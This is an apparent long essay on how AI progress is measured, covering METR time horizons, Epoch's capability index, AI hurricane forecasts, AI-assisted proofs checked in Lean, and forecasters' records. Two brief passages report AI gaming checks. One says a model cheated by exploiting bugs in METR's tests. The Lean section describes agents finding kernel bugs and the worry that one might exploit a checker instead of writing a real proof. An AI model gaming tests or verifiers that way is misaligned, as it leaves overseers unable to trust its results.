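1. METR pays skilled people to do a task and times them. They work in software, machine learning or computer security and have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much.
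2. An AI agent tries the same task, normally six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR repeats this over the whole set of tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

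log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's probability of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

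A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people it times are new to the project, so two hours is what a freelancer or new employee would need, and someone who knew the code might need much less.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. The table shows some later models. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

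| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

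METR found in its first paper that the longest time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. The latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about 10 each year. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise their spending on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding right answers) so quickly. METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

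### What a 50% success rate means

Gary Marcus has objected that people misread the graph and that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied greatly with the standard, from 14.5 hours at 50% success to 63 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March, and two days later Cotra gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours.

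The two February figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. Shortening the task from 14.5 hours to 63 minutes halves its length about 3.8 times and raises the odds of success from even (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%), so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.44. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about nine seconds. The 99% estimate is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. But a manager who took "14.5 hours" to mean that the model could be left alone for two working days would be badly misreading the chart, since the model would be expected to fail half of the tasks of that length.

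Small slips that add up over a long task can't explain all of this gap. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human takes, its 80% time horizon would be 32% of its 50% one, or 4.7 hours for Opus 4.6. The February estimate of its 80% horizon was less than a quarter of that, so the model must have been failing some fairly short tasks for other reasons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits a curve that assumes this constant risk to mathematical programming puzzles, and finds that it ranks models much as METR's curve does.

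In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across all the models. When a model tried a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. This suggests that a 50% success rate mostly reflects the share of tasks a model can do, and only partly its chance of succeeding on a given task.

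Marcus is right that the headline figure, which requires only 50% success, sounds better than it is. But METR also publishes a figure for 80% success and finds that the two grow at very similar rates, so the stricter standard lowers the estimates without slowing their growth much. The gap between the two figures is 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that the best models 14 months earlier completed half the time.

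### Is a longer task a harder task?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at Berkeley, has questioned whether a task is harder because it takes longer. Copying out a telephone directory by hand, for example, takes weeks but almost no skill. METR excludes work of that kind. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. It wants long tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. Excluding repetitive work answers the directory example, but it doesn't show that the hours a task takes a person measure its difficulty for a machine.

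METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 with METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was from which models had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to the time a person needs.

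Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to better than the standard curve, on all 12 measures tested.

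This flaw in the chart is real, but it doesn't show that recent progress is an illusion. The time horizons that change most are those between 2 and 15 minutes, which belong to models of GPT-4's generation. The later climb from half an hour to half a day was in a range where longer tasks are in fact harder. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours, they got almost exactly METR's chart. METR's estimates seem to track ability well even where the conversion to hours is doubtful.

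Raji's doubt is better supported outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to measure time horizons for understanding videos, where how long a task took humans had little to do with whether a model succeeded. They also cite another study that found a weak connection between the two across a broad range of paid work. A twelve-hour time horizon on METR's programming tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can do twelve hours of a solicitor's or an accountant's work.

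### Too few long tasks

METR's January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. With so few tasks, chance results on a few of them can greatly change the measured time horizon. If Opus 4.6's true success rate at 14.5 hours were 60% instead of 50%, its time horizon would be about 31 hours, and ten percentage points of 31 tasks is only about three tasks. This is why the confidence interval in the table runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release.

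The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new set is better, and it probably is, but METR had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, so part of the apparent speed comes from the selection. In June 2026, METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated by exploiting bugs in the test.

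The growth rate is much more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, re-analysed the trend treating the human times as uncertain. An error as large as the normal differences between people could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if everyone METR timed were twice as slow as a typical expert, all the time horizons would be twice as long as they should be but would still double just as often.

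An error that grew with the length of the task would have a different effect. ErnestScribbler asks METR for data to check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the lengths of the long tasks are underestimated, and the most recent models are further ahead than the chart shows.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The researchers added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the old set, and some open-ended ones that a program can't mark.

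Time horizons kept growing on tasks with checkable results. The longest are now about a working week and double roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. GPT-6 Astra is among the models that reach a week, which is several times the limit at which METR had stopped trusting its old measurements. It also takes METR beyond the range that Nguyen and Fithian studied, which ended at about 30 hours. They had warned a month earlier that longer tasks might not follow the same trend and that growth could flatten again.

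The models did worse on work that depends on judgement and gives no quick feedback on whether an answer is right. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the exercises. In one, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR chose tasks like these because they are part of AI research, and a model that could do them well could help build its successor.

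Press accounts of the second exercise don't agree. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. But METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the previous year's models. The accounts might be consistent if the bar is lower than actual usefulness. METR's wording is modest, but it records an improvement that "no model cleared the bar" leaves out.

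Two grades a year apart are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who had long argued that models do best where a computer can check the answer, welcomed the new exercises and wasn't surprised by the results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models by combining their benchmark scores, without using human time. Suppose an old model and a middling one are both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one are both tested on a hard benchmark. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch can then estimate how far apart the old and new models are, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. It does this with many models and benchmarks at once.

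Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days.

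A single number hides differences between subjects. In an earlier comparison by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It was well ahead in mathematics, with 170, but in software engineering it had 164 to Fable's 167. (Epoch had raised Astra's overall score to 169 by November, presumably because scores shift as new results come in.)

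The index also has a version of METR's problem with hours. A model with a higher score is very probably better, but ten points at the top of the scale may not represent as much improvement as ten points in the middle. Any finding that progress has sped up therefore depends on how Epoch built the scale as well as on the models.

The ECI and METR's measure both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is mainly evidence of progress on that kind of task. The ECI therefore supports METR's finding less than a completely separate measure would. In its study of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hardest and can reward right answers automatically. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools, but it had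 too little early data to rule one out.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a test of AI that nobody in the AI industry designed. Forecasts are made before the weather happens, so the answers can't be in the training data. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and compares their forecasts, including Google DeepMind's, with its own official ones.

Agence France-Presse reported in November 2026, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. A town deciding whether to evacuate can therefore get an equally accurate forecast a day earlier. The National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model's forecasts with the center's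 official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The center's forecasters could see the model's output before issuing their own forecasts, which makes the model's lead more impressive.

The 30% could shrink, because part of one season contains few storms and five-day forecasts of the same storm tend to be right or wrong together. DeepMind's model is also a specialised system that can't write text. Bender's warning about lumping different technologies together applies here, because good hurricane forecasts are no evidence that chatbots are good at anything. But the forecasts do refute the broader claim that AI succeeds only in tests the industry sets for itself.

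### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR says an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task in METR's January set has 3.2 of the 16 kinds of "messiness" that METR rates, and no task has more than 8. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

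Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A research group's work isn't typical of office work, but it is the sort of writing and analysis that people often expect these models to take over first.

The largest gap appears in data from the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their models' performance on real internal tasks. METR hadn't measured the newest models at 80% success, so Naam uses estimates converted from the models' ECI scores. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best model available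 on 1 September is 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The title of Naam's article is overstated. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated well past the point where METR called its own measurements unreliable. METR also said it expected time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and a ratio of 33 is less than that, at about one and a half orders of magnitude.

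Some of the gap may also come from tasks that nobody could do, an objection that critics raised with Naam. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, but employees sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, or describe a task too poorly for anyone to do it. If 15% of requests can't be done, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% can't be done, even a perfect model would score below 80%, so it would have no 80% time horizon.

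Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Impossible requests can't easily explain this, because employees would have had to start making many more of them over the summer. If they didn't, the models were improving faster on test tasks than on the work OpenAI's staff gave them. The finding rests on four months of data from one company, whereas METR's chart covers seven years. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to publish a figure that makes its models look worse, and its data cover the kind of work that METR's tasks leave out.

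## What do the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 show?

Mathematics is a good test of the charge of hype. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive made a false claim about what GPT-5 had solved, but less than a year later OpenAI's models solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Outsiders can also check a proof themselves, which they can rarely do with a benchmark score.

### The Erdős claim

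Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from Erdős's collection and made progress on 11 more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

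Some of the coverage then understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. But finding ten papers that the keeper of the list had missed was useful, and OpenAI could truthfully have boasted about it. Landymore concluded, reasonably given the evidence at the time, that scientists mostly used generative AI to search the literature and that people should doubt any claim of a breakthrough.

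It was out of date by May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved one of Erdős's own conjectures. Erdős had guessed an upper limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Gary Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" but advised scepticism in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

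### What AI proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth flow must stay smooth under these equations, or whether they can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. This solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. (Real water doesn't reach infinite speed, so the proof exposes a limit of the equations.)

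On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a stronger result, a proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that they relied heavily on AI and that their proof has a version a computer can check.

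On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they cover 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had put to its model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried. Professional mathematicians had not solved any of these problems, so 6% is a better result than it would be on an exam.

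Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to 18 October and a computer-checkable version to the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025. Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had long assumed this hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

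On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, the task of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that meets every nutritional requirement. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, usually in far more than three dimensions, and at least one of its corners is always a best plan. The classic method moves along the edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short route along the edges always exists. OpenAI's models disproved it, so on some problems any method that only moves along edges can take an extremely long time. Their other result is an algorithm for linear programming that is always efficient, however many digits the numbers in the problem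 have.

The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found together. Alpöge released it on 20 November, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes proof. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. Bernhard Riemann connected the irregularities to the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one straight line.

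A company that tries thousands of problems can succeed by solving only the ones that suit its software. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that this objection fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of powerful AI. He is right, but the objection still applies to much of the October release.

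### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The user writes out a statement and every step of its proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something already proved, so an argument with a gap fails however persuasive it is.

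Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean those include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

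People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than advertised is a bigger problem. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 theorems in its October release, and Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

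For the Riemann hypothesis this step was easy. The statement is one line in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people have checked carefully. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

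The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

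They used several checkers because checkers have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, explains that AI agents are good at finding these bugs and found some in Lean's kernel in 2026 (de Moura, 2026). People began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen one try unless somebody asked it to. He still built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

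Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Without other checks, confidence in Anthropic's result would have depended on Anthropic's own model, but Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the Riemann proof in 28 minutes. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test. Nobody has to trust Anthropic that the proof is correct, so it belongs at the top of the earlier ranking of evidence.

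The October release shows the value of checking proofs by computer. OpenAI withdrew three of the release's papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

But checking the proofs in Lean would not have exposed the false claim about the Erdős problems. The solutions GPT-5 found were presumably correct, so they would have passed. The claim was false because other people had already published those solutions, and only someone who knows the literature can find that out.

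### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its proof. A blog post reproduced on bubbles.town says that Buckmaster had described their progress hours earlier. They were building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and had three results ready. They were holding back a fourth until Lean had finished checking it.

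Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing it. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science reports both accounts. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) reports that 24 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter of objection.

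OpenAI's denial could be true and still leave part of the complaint unanswered. Even if nobody at OpenAI saw the unpublished work, the company would have benefited from learning that two experts thought a certain approach was about to succeed. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing what it told its agents and when. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Alpöge works for OpenAI's main rival.

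Experts had made a similar complaint in August, when they accused OpenAI of research misconduct over an earlier batch of ten results (Howlett, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

Credit for the Riemann hypothesis is also complicated. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, so Anthropic's biggest success builds partly on its competitor's work. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, though he says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

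### How much people contributed, and what it cost

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work throughout. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it unaided. He was correcting the many people on social media who thought that Claude had proved the hypothesis alone.

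Alpöge's own account supports the first part. He writes that he chose to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and steered Claude to the right setting for them, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a surprising suggestion at a central point in the argument, and says there were dozens of such moments. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to overstate Claude's contribution, but his account is more believable than a press release because he also has a reason, as a mathematician, to keep the credit for such a famous proof.

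Nobody has reported testing whether Claude could have managed without him. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what models can do with little help, because no expert could have spent weeks guiding the model on each of the 4,000 problems.

Information about costs is also patchy. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, which is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. The October results were far cheaper. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 problems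 on which it reported something. That is less than a mathematician earns in a few months, but it excludes the cost of developing the model.

### OpenAI's secrecy

On 5 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) criticised the company for a lack of transparency that was still causing problems two months after its first advances. Others had already made this complaint in more detail. The day after the October release, Marcus's *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) objected that OpenAI had not described its procedure, training methods or failure rate, and said the report would never pass peer review. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the papers came with the prompts OpenAI had used, and that the "reasoning traces" supplied with those ten were summaries.

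OpenAI answered that it had consulted a group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and drawn on their advice. It followed some of that advice, for example by publishing quickly. But the group's first request was that companies stop testing their models on hard mathematical problems, and OpenAI openly said it was testing its models this way, according to *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. The group declined to say whether OpenAI had complied and left that judgment to the mathematical community.

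Some of Marcus's questions were soon answered. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues could compare the 372 problems with the 4,000 attempted, which gives a rough failure rate. They also noticed that the success rate was well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rest of the criticism stands. Keeping the method secret doesn't make a checked proof less true, but it means outsiders can't work out how much came from the model and how much from the way people used it.

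### How the sceptics responded

Marcus is the best-known sceptic to have replied at length, and his views have changed a lot. In *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) he wrote that language models don't truly understand multiplication, however much data they train on. The model he was discussing got about 70% of its sums right, and he insisted that there is no partial credit in mathematics. Three years later he called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". The proof meets his earlier standard, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

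He thinks, though, that people have misread the proof's significance. It depended on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which astonished people but led to little outside chess. He also notes that the news barely moved Anthropic's share price.

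The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus's argument that checking was decisive is stronger. He says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction fits METR's finding that models still do worse on work that needs judgement.

Marcus also says that, as far as he has heard, the proof has introduced no new techniques. Alpöge describes several in his announcement, but it will be hard to tell how useful they are. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value a proof partly for what it teaches them, so for now this one has given them only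 some of what they wanted.

The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, leaves open whether the ability will carry over to other fields, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything people can test conclusively, including building better AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests, since both think success depends on having a reliable check. But Marcus underestimates how much work outside mathematics can be reliably checked. For example, a programmer can run a program against its tests, and a hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

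## Whose predictions about AI came true?

People on every side of the argument point to old predictions that came true, as Marcus does with what he predicted about mathematics. Nobody can judge such a claim fairly unless the forecast gave a date, a probability and an event that anyone would recognise. Few public statements about AI include all three. Whoever judges the forecasts also has to choose them before looking at the results, because anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right.

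For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

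The score also penalizes people who repeatedly predict that something is about to happen. Someone who says every year for ten years, with 90% confidence, that a technology will arrive within the year would average 0.73 if it arrived in the tenth. That is far worse than giving it a 50% chance every year, even though the last prediction was correct.

Bill Gates also predicted several times that speech recognition would become mainstream. *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026) repeats a list of the dates by which he said this would happen: 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini, a speech researcher who admits to making such promises himself, says that only a completely different technology met the expectations of those years.

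Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and want to hire more. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of scans. His forecast combined a claim about what software could do with a claim about radiologists' jobs, which involve more than reading scans.

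### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people who consistently beat their peers in forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

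| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is about 0.84. Over the four questions the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58, so both would have done better by answering 50% every time.

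One terrible score is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and would then have an excellent average score of 0.02. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. If the questions were unrelated, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the questions are related, since a better language model will probably do better on all of them, so the misses are better described as one big mistake that both groups made about the speed of progress.

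Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

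Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individually, however, they failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than the trend formula.

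Forecasters had underestimated AI before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, in which they expected too little progress on benchmarks in 2021 and again in 2023. Experts were further off than the other forecasters in the later contest but closer in the 2022 tournament, so expertise doesn't seem to improve forecasts reliably.

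These forecasters had incentives to be accurate, and most had nothing to sell. If an executive had promised in 2022 that AI would reach Olympiad gold within three years, nearly all would have called it hype.

### Ninety percent of the code

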